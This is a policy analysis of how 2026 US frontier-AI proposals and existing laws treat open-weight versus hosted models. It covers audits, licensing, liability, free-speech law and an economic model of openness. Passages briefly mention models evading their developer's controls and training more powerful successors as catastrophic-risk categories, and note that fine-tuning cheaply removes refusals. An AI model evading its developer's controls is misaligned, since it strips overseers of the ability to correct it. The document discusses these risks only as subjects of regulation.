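On 29 September, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the term that Trump now wants federal agencies to use for AI. The executives came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a two-page document that asks companies training and deploying frontier models for four layers of control:

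1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees all this.

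The Accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said that companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) uses the same phrase to sum up the Accord's terms.

The Accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the White House published dates that the companies had agreed with its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards in place and aim to have held a board committee meeting. The companies set no date for the auditors to finish their work.

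The reported terms do not distinguish between hosted and open-weight models. Meta and Nvidia, which publish weights and signed the July letter, have therefore accepted the same commitments as Anthropic. Those commitments are equally practical for both kinds of model during training. But after an open release, a company cannot monitor most of the deployment, and an audit can improve only later versions, as under the Illinois law.

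An audit would therefore be most useful before the weights are published, but the Accord does not appear to require one then. Meta published the weights of Muse Spark two and a half months before the deadline for hiring an auditor. The reported terms also do not mention an adversarial fine-tuning test or a result that would stop a release. If Meta included such a test in its own controls, the auditor could check that it worked as intended. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

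## Bills before Congress in late 2026

While companies worked towards the Accord's deadlines, members of Congress were drafting laws to make outside checks compulsory. They had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September 2026, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). In early December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) singled out three serious ones on frontier models: the FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations, and would let the government block dangerous models.

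Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, releasing a model's weights is a change that can require a new risk assessment. California's law leaves that question open. Neither the comparison by Hashim and colleagues nor the sponsors' announcement of the SAFE AI Act mentions open weights.

### Where the bills stand

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. It came seven weeks after a much longer discussion draft, a pace that *Congress moves at tech pace* calls fast for Congress on any subject. The July version would have preempted new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure, according to the newsletter Policy Gradients. In November Trahan released a revision, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor, that sets minimum requirements and lets states go further. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim,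 Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revision also adds a category of catastrophic risk for AI that can train a more powerful successor by itself.

Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November, followed by a discussion draft. Democratic Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December in a news release carried by Targeted News Service.

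None of these bills is close to becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the July version of FRONTIER as pending in a House committee, and any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

The table uses the July text for FRONTIER's details and the comparison by Hashim and colleagues for the other two bills. A dash marks a point the comparison does not cover.

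| | FRONTIER | SAFE AI | MONITOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duties | Letting a third party use, modify or copy the model | Internal or external deployment | Release |
| What has to come first | A published safety framework and a transparency report | Tests against government safety standards | Government approval |
| Who tests | Licensed private verifiers, for the largest developers | Government evaluators inside the company | Independent verification organisations |
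| Who can block a model | Commerce Department | Commerce Secretary | The government, through a licensing system |
| Open weights | Publishing them can count as a substantial modification | – | – |
| Copies modified by others | Partly covered, and unclear | – | – |
| Foreign developers | Covered if they operate in US commerce | – | – |

### How the FRONTIER Act treats publication

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, defines "deploy" almost exactly as California's SB 53 does, so it covers both hosting and publication. The bill applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment, so a developer could give its weights to auditors without triggering the release duties.

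A "large" developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and pay for an annual independent audit of its compliance. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a developer must also provide a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model.

Under the bill, a significant change in how a developer deploys a model is a substantial modification. The bill's examples include adding a fine-tuning service and "releasing a model weight". A company that hosts a model in January and publishes the weights in June would therefore normally have to file a second report in June, even though the weights are the same.

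The change must be one that "necessitates" an assessment of catastrophic risk, but a developer may not know whether an assessment is necessary until it has done one. The Commerce Department would have 180 days after enactment to write clearer criteria. The second report could also come out on the same day as the weights, leaving officials no time to act on it before release.

#### Who faces a private verifier

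Only "very large" developers have to undergo an assessment by a licensed verifier. The bill measures size over the previous three years and counts a developer's affiliates:

| | Gross revenue | Spending on AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

A developer has to meet both conditions to qualify as very large. Meta would qualify despite giving models away, because its advertising revenue counts. A stand-alone laboratory that spent $12 billion and earned $3 billion would not, even if its model was as capable as Meta's. Like SB 53's revenue test, this favours laboratories that give their models away.

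#### A standard that weighs benefits against risks

The verifier has to judge whether the developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. This is nearly the same comparison as in the irreversibility argument.

In the invented example there, a verifier could accept a 5% chance that the hosted model had an undetected dangerous capability, but only a 0.28% chance for the published one. The same wording would therefore require much stronger evidence before open release, provided the verifier counted harm over the whole time people would use the model. The standard is also stricter than NTIA's, under which the government would have restricted weights only if the risks substantially outweighed the benefits.

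Verifiers would have their own reasons to be careful with open weights. If models a verifier has verified fail to meet the standard, the Commerce Department would have to revoke its licence. The verifier could keep its licence by showing that it reported the problem and recommended an adequate correction, which the developer then failed to make. It could report the problem and recommend the correction after the original assessment, in a supplemental report. For a hosted model, the correction might be a new filter, but for published weights there may be no adequate correction, so a verifier that misses a dangerous capability would have little chance of repairing its mistake.

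However, the bill defines an assessment as a review of the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and mitigation. Such a review is broader than a test of one model and doesn't necessarily happen just before a release.

#### Earlier open models as a baseline

The bill is ambiguous about marginal risk. Like SB 53, it excludes harm from information that people can find in a similar form elsewhere, but not if the only other sources are foundation models.

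But the part of the definition that covers weapons applies only to assistance "that is not publicly available". A developer could argue that help anyone can get from a free download is publicly available, so each open release would make the next one easier to justify. The sponsors could fix this inconsistency between the two clauses by repeating the words about foundation models in both.

#### Modified copies and foreign laboratories

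SB 1047 would have required developers to test for fine-tuning by other people. The July text of FRONTIER does not include such fine-tuning in its list of what a framework must cover. A developer could therefore limit its assessment to the model it releases, unless the Commerce Department's minimum requirements for frameworks covered more.

The bill also leaves unclear who is responsible for a modified copy. It counts both the original training run and any later fine-tuning that "the developer applies" towards the 10^26 threshold. Under a literal reading, somebody who spends $50 fine-tuning a downloaded frontier model has trained a frontier model. The bill's drafters probably didn't intend this result, though the size tests would exempt that person from the duties of a large developer.

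Incident reporting has a similar problem. The bill's list of critical safety incidents includes unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights. If a licence forbids users from removing the model's refusals, each removal might count as an incident, and the developer would hear about very few of them. If the licence allows any modification, none of these changes would be unauthorised, so there would be fewer reportable incidents even though the model was no safer.

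A frontier developer is any entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained a frontier model. The definition is not limited to American companies, so a Chinese laboratory whose weights Americans download could fall under it. Enforcing the duties would be much harder if the laboratory had no American staff, customers or assets.

### One release under MONITOR and SAFE

The example company from the comparison of state laws wants to host its model in January and publish the weights in June. Filters protect the hosted model well, but the model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon once fine-tuning has removed its refusals.

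#### MONITOR: a licence

Under MONITOR, the company would need approval before the January release. An independent verification organisation would evaluate the model, and the filters could reasonably be the basis for approval.

The outcome in June depends on what the licence covers. If it covers the model, the company could publish the weights under an approval the regulator gave assuming nobody would have them. If it covers a particular way of making the model available, the company would have to apply again, and the regulator would probably refuse because of the evidence from the fine-tuned version. The regulator could avoid the problem by approving the hosted service on condition that the weights stay private.

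Hashim and colleagues describe MONITOR as in effect formalising the Trump administration's current approach. That seems right for hosted models, but MONITOR could reverse the approach to open weights, because the White House framework reportedly excludes them and a licence requirement for every advanced model would cover them.

Licensing also puts the burden of proof on the company, so the weights stay private if the evidence is poor. Under a power to suspend models, such as the one in FRONTIER, the company may publish the weights unless officials step in, and those officials would have no better evidence than the company.

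#### SAFE: government testers and a power to block

Under SAFE, government evaluators would work inside the company and test the model before the company's own staff used it, so they would know the model long before June. They could also fine-tune it without the company sending the weights anywhere, which would remove one of the main obstacles to a full-access audit.

The model would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block its release if it seemed unacceptably dangerous. Those standards would largely determine whether the June release went ahead. If they required evaluators to test the version that outsiders would have, the company could host the model but not publish it. Both releases might pass if evaluators only had to test the model with its refusals intact.

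The Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt models, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. Until then, the government could stop a dangerous release but would lack the routine testing that could help identify one. For open weights, officials would have to act before publication, relying mostly on what the developer chose to tell them. Eighteen months is more than twice UK AISI's estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones in cyber capability.

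The emergency power may also have a narrow trigger. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs describes it as targeted authority for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". If criminals will need several months to adapt a model, it may not pose an immediate danger on the day its developer uploads it, but an order would not fully work after that day.

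### What an order could still do after publication

An order issued after publication would still require the developer to stop offering the file and close its own hosted version. If the order also applied to the download platforms and cloud companies that MacCarthy points to, most businesses would stop using the model.

It is uncertain whether FRONTIER's suspension power would extend to copies of a model that other people offer for download. A platform that offers a copy makes the model available to third parties, which fits the definition of "deploy". But the duties in the July text fall mainly on the developer that trained the model, and a suspension order addressed only to that developer would leave other people's copies online.

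The invented example can show how much harm a takedown might prevent. A dangerous model causes harm of 10 per month for 36 months, and the benefit of releasing it is 1. Suppose officials discover the danger after two months and issue an order that ends some share of the remaining misuse.

| Share of later misuse that the order ends | Total harm if the model is dangerous | Highest tolerable chance that it is |
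|---|---|---|
| None | 360 | 0.28% |
| 40% | 224 | 0.45% |
| 90% | 54 | 1.9% |
| All, as when a host withdraws its model | 20 | 5% |

Open release is considerably safer if a takedown order ends 90% of the misuse, but the developer still needs much better evidence than a host does. Which row applies also depends on the danger, because an order would end a larger share of casual misuse, such as making fake sexual images, than of planned attacks.

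### The Anthropic and Senate drafts

Two other proposals would let the government block models. Both would also override some state laws. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model's "release or use" only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or the model evading its developer's controls.

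The word "use" might let officials order American companies to stop running an open-weight model that they had already downloaded, but the rest of the test fits open weights badly. Imminence raises the same difficulty as under SAFE. A downloaded copy is also outside its developer's controls from the start, so it is hard to say what evading them would mean.

Independent evaluators would periodically examine a laboratory and its models, and would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent risk. Three days is a short delay for a hosted model, but users downloading an open-weight model at the rate they downloaded gpt-oss-120b would make about 300,000 copies in that time.

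*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than FRONTIER and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. That may be true of hosted models, since the Commerce Department was able to act against Fable with a letter. It is less clearly true of open weights. Export law generally does not cover them once they are public, so even a narrow power over their use would be new. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it would revise the bill after the criticism.

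Senate negotiators were working on a separate draft in September. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that it combined a power to block unsafe models with a duty of care for AI companies. A duty of care usually requires reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. Developers know that anyone with a model's weights can cheaply remove its refusals, so a court could expect more precautions before open release than before hosting, even if the law never mentioned weights.

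### Liability and the safe-harbour proposal

SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A developer that hosts its model can limit this risk by monitoring the model and stopping it, but one that publishes the weights cannot. If publishers remained liable for every copy, they might owe damages for an attack by a version that a stranger had retrained, which would give them a strong reason never to publish. If their liability ended when somebody downloaded the weights, they would escape liability that a host would bear for the same behaviour.

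The Manhattan Institute's proposed safe harbour for open-weight release responds to the first possibility. Its effect on safety would depend on what developers had to do to qualify. If they had to carry out an adversarial fine-tuning test before release and publish the results, the safe harbour would give companies a reason to accept an evidence requirement. If they only had to publish the weights under a standard licence, it would reward open release without requiring any evidence.

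MacCarthy's case for equal treatment is closer to FRONTIER's approach. Equal rules can still account for the difference between hosting and publishing. FRONTIER applies the same comparison of benefits and risks to both, with different results because the risks differ. A safe harbour limited to open weights would instead give publishers special protection for the kind of release they cannot reverse.

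Supporters of open models can reply that equal rules would not be equal in practice if Chinese laboratories ignored them. The objection is strongest against MONITOR, under which an American company might wait for approval while a Chinese rival posted similar weights. The regulator could consider those weights and approve the American model because it added little risk, but the least careful foreign laboratory would then in effect set the standard for American releases.

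## Why rules often bind hosted services more tightly

Under several laws and policies, developers that publish their weights face lighter requirements than developers that host the same model, even though only a host can reverse its decision later. Officials sometimes wrote this difference into a rule deliberately. In other cases, it followed from older ideas about services or exports that nobody had revised to account for open weights. Better drafting can close these unintended gaps, but deliberate exemptions will last until their supporters give them up.

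### Laws that attach to a service

A hosted service has an operator with an address, customers and usually revenue, and a regulator can order that operator to stop. China's Interim Measures apply to service operators, so a laboratory that only posts weights does not have to complete a security assessment under them.

One practical reason to put some duties on operators is that the companies hosting a model can count its downloads or queries, which the developer of an open model may struggle to do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), whose findings shaped SB 53, recommends tracking a model's effects through these companies, whether they host it for download or for use.

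This explanation fits some other laws poorly. New York's amended law applies to the laboratory that trained a model, not to companies that only host it. California's definition of "deploy" covers both open-weight release and hosted deployment, and the EU AI Act applies to companies that supply a model commercially, even as a free download. US export law is based on transfers of technology, so it is hard to apply to ordinary use of a hosted model.

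### Duties that need continuing control

Only someone who controls a model can carry out many safety duties, such as monitoring how people use it or withdrawing it. SB 1047 therefore limited its shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled. The EU's Code of Practice calls for less monitoring from a company that only publishes weights, and SB 53's duty to secure a model's weights ends when the developer publishes them.

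However, loss of control explains only the duties that apply after release. Testing a model before release requires access to the weights, which every developer has at that point. Loss of control therefore cannot explain why the White House framework reportedly asks for early access to closed models only. Under the irreversibility argument, it is a reason to do the opposite and ask developers who publish weights for stronger evidence before release, as the Code of Practice does.

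### Publication as protected speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech. If publishing weights is speech, requiring developers to get approval first would resemble censorship before publication, which American courts rarely allow. Otherwise, the government can regulate weights much like any other product.

Courts first ask whether an activity is expressive enough for the First Amendment to cover it. If it is, they ask how strong a reason the government needs to restrict it. Strict scrutiny requires a compelling reason and a narrow rule. Intermediate scrutiny, which is easier to satisfy, requires an important aim unrelated to suppressing ideas and a rule that restricts speech no more than necessary.

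Four appeals court cases about computer code have shaped the argument:

| Case | What somebody wanted to publish | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bernstein (Ninth Circuit, 1999) | Source code for encryption | Covered, but the court later withdrew the opinion |
| Junger (Sixth Circuit, 2000) | Source code for encryption, as a teaching example | Protected, subject to intermediate scrutiny |
| Corley (Second Circuit, 2001) | A program that unlocks copy-protected DVDs | Covered, but the court upheld the ban |
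| Defense Distributed (Third Circuit, 2026) | Files for 3D-printing guns | Complaint dismissed; purely functional code is not covered |

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student, needed a government licence to publish an encryption program. The Ninth Circuit ruled in his favour because cryptographers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, to explain their ideas to one another. It did not rule on object code, the form that machines run. The court later withdrew the opinion for a rehearing that never took place, so the best-known "code is speech" ruling has no legal force, though other courts still cite it.

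In Corley, the Second Circuit accepted that programmers can communicate through code, but upheld the ban because the law targeted what the program did to DVDs. *Expressive Software Development* (Silva, 2026) finds that courts have struck down few statutes on these grounds, and cites the legal scholar Kyle Langvardt's observation that the government has never lost one of these cases under intermediate scrutiny.

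The newest ruling is even less favourable to publishers. New Jersey made it a crime to distribute gun-printing files to unlicensed people in the state, and the company Defense Distributed sued. Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, wrote for a unanimous court that the First Amendment does not cover code merely because it is code, since otherwise laws against spreading ransomware would be suspect too. Under the ruling, courts should consider what kind of code it is, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, its purpose and what, if anything, it communicates.

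*Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) calls this a new five-factor test. The court had little chance to apply it because the complaint contained too few facts about the files. As Josh C points out in *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court*, the decision is therefore narrower than a ruling that no gun file is protected. The company asked the Supreme Court in August to hear the case. Edwards (2026) reports in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case* that the Court told New Jersey to respond by 26 October, which shows that at least one justice was interested but does not mean the Court will take the case.

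#### Whether weights are speech

None of these cases concerned AI weights. In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, Rozenshtein (2024) argues that weights are clearly not speech. Their main use is to make a machine do something. A programmer can read a small model's source code and see what it does, but the weights are a list of numbers, typically billions of them, and even an expert learns almost nothing from them without running the model or analysing it by computer.

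Rozenshtein allows two exceptions. Restricting weights might violate people's right to use a model, though most users rely on hosted models and don't need the weights. Someone might also publish weights to protest AI regulation. The First Amendment would then apply, but the government could still win under a test like intermediate scrutiny.

An essay in Lawfare takes the opposite view, arguing that language models have a clear claim to be pure speech, protected by strict scrutiny, because of how developers make them and what they consist of. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question open and recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections regardless.

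Under the Third Circuit's factors, Rozenshtein has the better argument about large general-purpose models, which people download to run rather than read. A researcher would have a stronger free-speech claim if they published a small model's weights with a paper so that others could check how the model stores facts, because the weights would help communicate a finding.

Even if publishers won in court, the ruling would affect some evidence requirements more than others. A licence like the one in the MONITOR Act would be the most open to challenge, since it would let the government stop publication. Clear criteria, quick decisions and access to a court would make it easier to defend. SB 53 is less open to challenge because a developer can publish when it likes once it has posted its report.

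The free-speech explanation best fits US export law's exclusion of published technology, although the exception for gun files shows that officials believe they can regulate some published files. Free-speech concerns did not stop the California and New York legislatures from passing bans on unreasonably risky releases, including open-weight releases. The explanation also explains little outside the United States. Open Future's *Code is speech, and speech is free* cites Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights as protection for sharing research results, but the AI Act's recitals justify its open-source exemption by transparency, research and economic growth.

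### Enforcement after copies spread

When the Commerce Department wanted Fable and Mythos offline, it only had to write to one company. An order against a model with published weights would have to reach everyone with a copy. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether anyone could implement a ban on open weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

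The best point at which to control open weights is the upload, where China's draft export rules apply. Rules are hard to enforce on copies already released, which explains why those copies are left alone, but not why some rules require nothing before the first release.

American officials cannot inspect a model in Hangzhou before its developer uploads it. This limit on enforcement may explain why the White House framework leaves out Chinese open models, but it does not explain why the framework also leaves out American ones.

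### The value governments place on open models

Governments also have reasons to want open models. Small companies can build on them without depending on a few large laboratories, researchers can study them, and a country can run them without relying on a foreign provider. *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) cites a European estimate that about €1 billion invested in open-source software benefited Europe's economy by €65 billion to €95 billion. It also reports that the main developers of open models scored on average 20 percentage points higher than those of closed models on a 2023 transparency index.

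The European estimate is about software, whose users can read and repair the code, so it may not apply to models. It is also of little use for judging evidence requirements, because a month of testing would only delay the benefits of an open model, not destroy them as a ban would.

The value governments place on openness may explain a wide range of these rules. China's commerce ministry justified its automatic export licence for published weights as support for an open-source ecosystem, and press accounts link the White House exemption to competition with China. EU lawmakers also valued open models but did not exempt those in the systemic-risk class, so governments can value openness without exempting the most capable models.

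### Deliberate exemptions and unplanned gaps

| Lighter treatment of open weights | Explanation that fits best | Did officials choose it? |
|---|---|---|
| China: no security assessment before posting weights | The law attaches to services | They chose to spare research, apparently without open weights in mind |
| China's draft export rules: automatic licence for publication | Value of open models | Yes |
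| EU AI Act: less documentation below the systemic-risk class | Value of open models | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice: less monitoring after release | Loss of control | Yes |
| US export law: published weights excluded | Protection of publication, and enforcement | They inherited a general rule, then kept it for AI in 2025 |
| SB 53: possibly no new report when a hosted model's weights come out | None; the text is unclear | Probably not |
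| White House framework: no review of open models | Value of open models | Yes, according to press reports |

Officials wrote most of the deliberate exemptions because they value open models. The unintended gaps exist mainly because laws were designed around services or a model's first release. Officials also made some narrow exceptions because publishers lose control of a model once they release its weights. These exceptions cover only the duties a publisher cannot carry out.

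The gap in SB 53 is easier to fix than the White House one. The FRONTIER Act would close it by counting publication of a model's weights as a possible substantial modification. Closing the White House gap would take a change of policy, since officials reportedly knew what they were leaving out.

### How equal duties can weigh more on open developers

Supporters of open models see the opposite imbalance. In *Considerations for governing open foundation models* (Science, 2024), Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues argue that most proposed rules do not mention open models but may still affect them more than closed ones. Their 2023 policy brief of the same name explains how this could happen.

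Their main example is liability for what other people do with a model. Users can modify an open model to produce illegal material, and the developer cannot stop them. If the law held developers responsible for the output of modified versions, publishing weights could expose them to severe claims. Companies with closed models have enough control over those models that some already promise to cover their customers' copyright liability.

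Duties to mark AI-generated content create a similar problem, because text watermarks do not survive fine-tuning. Kapoor and colleagues argue that both kinds of rule cause this problem if they apply strictly to the original developer.

A developer that publishes its training data is more exposed to copyright lawsuits than one that keeps the same data secret, because copyright owners can find their work more easily. Bommasani and colleagues call this a perverse incentive and suggest that compulsory disclosure could sometimes help by removing the advantage of secrecy.

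They add that open developers are more likely to be short of money than the largest AI companies, which mostly keep their models closed. They would rather governments act where harm can be stopped more directly, for instance by screening buyers of synthetic DNA or working with the platforms that spread false content. They also doubt that rules should depend on weights alone, because a hostile group with the training data and code could train a similar model itself.

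Much of the brief's evidence on misuse dates from 2023 and is of little use for judging current models. Its argument about burdens is still more relevant, because publishers still cannot control other people's copies. But an unequal burden can be fair. A publisher may face more liability because its release creates more risk, and it chose to give up the control that would have limited that risk. The argument is strongest where a duty burdens publishers heavily without preventing harm.

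#### One reporting duty under two wordings

Suppose a law requires developers to report serious incidents involving their models, including modified versions. Suppose also that one company hosts its model, another publishes its model's weights, and each model is involved in ten incidents in a year. The host finds eight of its incidents in its logs. The publisher learns of one from a newspaper. A report costs €10,000 to prepare, and the fine for each missing report is €100,000.

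| What the law says | Host | Publisher of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Report the incidents you know about | 8 reports, €80,000 | 1 report, €10,000 |
| Report every incident | 8 reports and 2 fines, €280,000 | 1 report and 9 fines, €910,000 |

The first wording binds the host more tightly and leaves officials knowing almost nothing about the open model. The second wording supports Bommasani and colleagues, because the publisher is fined more than three times as much as the host for incidents it could not see. These fines would produce few additional reports and would mainly give the company a reason to stop publishing weights.

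Liability for other people's modifications, which the SAFE AI Act would impose, raises the same problem. A law could avoid both extremes by judging each developer by what it did while it still had control. A publisher loses control at release, so it would be judged on whether it had tested what others could turn the model into.

### Whether exemptions lead developers to publish

If rules place fewer duties on developers of open models, a company might publish its model's weights to avoid the stricter requirements. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses game theory to examine this incentive.

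Their model has two players, a developer with a general-purpose model and a specialist company that adapts it, for example for medical use. A regulator first decides how open a model must be to count as open source, on a scale from 0 (closed) to 1 (fully open), and how much falling short will cost a developer. The two companies then bargain over how to share the revenue. The developer chooses how open to make its model, and the specialist decides how much to invest in improving it.

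Opening the model costs the developer some of its paid revenue and requires work on documentation and release. In return, it gains reputation, pays less for hosting and, if it meets the definition, avoids the regulatory cost. Let t be the regulator's threshold for openness, A the model's performance at the start and F its performance after the specialist's work. Let s be the developer's share of the revenue if the model is closed, r its gain in reputation from opening and c the cost of hosting, with all three measured per unit of performance. Rearranging the paper's result, the developer opens the model only if the regulatory cost is above

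t × [A + (s − r − c) × F]

A stricter definition of open source can lead to less openness. Suppose, using invented numbers, that A and F are both 1, s = 0.5, r = 0.1 and c = 0.05. The break-even cost is 0.27 under a lenient definition (t = 0.2) and about 0.41 under a stricter one (t = 0.3). If the duties on closed models cost 0.3, the developer opens its model under the lenient definition but keeps it closed under the stricter one.

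The model's starting performance also matters. If A and F are both 10, the break-even cost under the lenient definition rises to 2.7, so the developer would rather pay 0.3 and keep its revenue. Qiu and colleagues find that well-chosen rules can leave both companies better off when the model is weak, but can at most shift gains from the developer to the specialist when it is strong. If the threshold and the cost are both too high, the developer may not release the model.

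These results depend on strong simplifications. The paper reduces openness to one number, although a company can publish weights and keep its data secret. It assumes particular formulas for costs and revenue and mostly leaves out competition between developers. More importantly for safety rules, it generally treats openness and better performance as good, though Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that a regulator must also consider the risks. The paper can therefore show when an exemption encourages publication, but not whether publication is desirable.

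Developers with weak models may have the most to gain from publishing them to escape duties. In the EU, such a developer would mostly avoid paperwork, because a systemic-risk model keeps its safety duties even when it is open. The White House framework exempts the most capable open models, but avoiding a review of up to 30 days is worth little compared with the revenue that a leading closed model can earn.

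An exemption from safety tests could still attract the developers whose models most need testing. Duties cost more for a company that expects its tests to go badly, because it may face delays and awkward questions. In the example with the lenient definition, a developer that expects a cost of 0.1 would keep its model closed, while one that expects 0.4 would publish its weights.

Qiu and colleagues cite no real case of a company opening weights to avoid regulation. They show that weaker models tend to be more open, which fits their theory, but a company may also give away a weak model because few people would pay for it. Meta announced its plan to publish Muse Spark 1.2 six days after officials presented the White House framework. The timing is weak evidence that Meta was avoiding regulation, since Meta reportedly might not have had to submit its closed models and had said in April that it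 hoped to open later versions. Showing that a company opened a model to escape a duty would require evidence of its motives, such as internal messages that compare the cost of the duty with the cost of opening the model.
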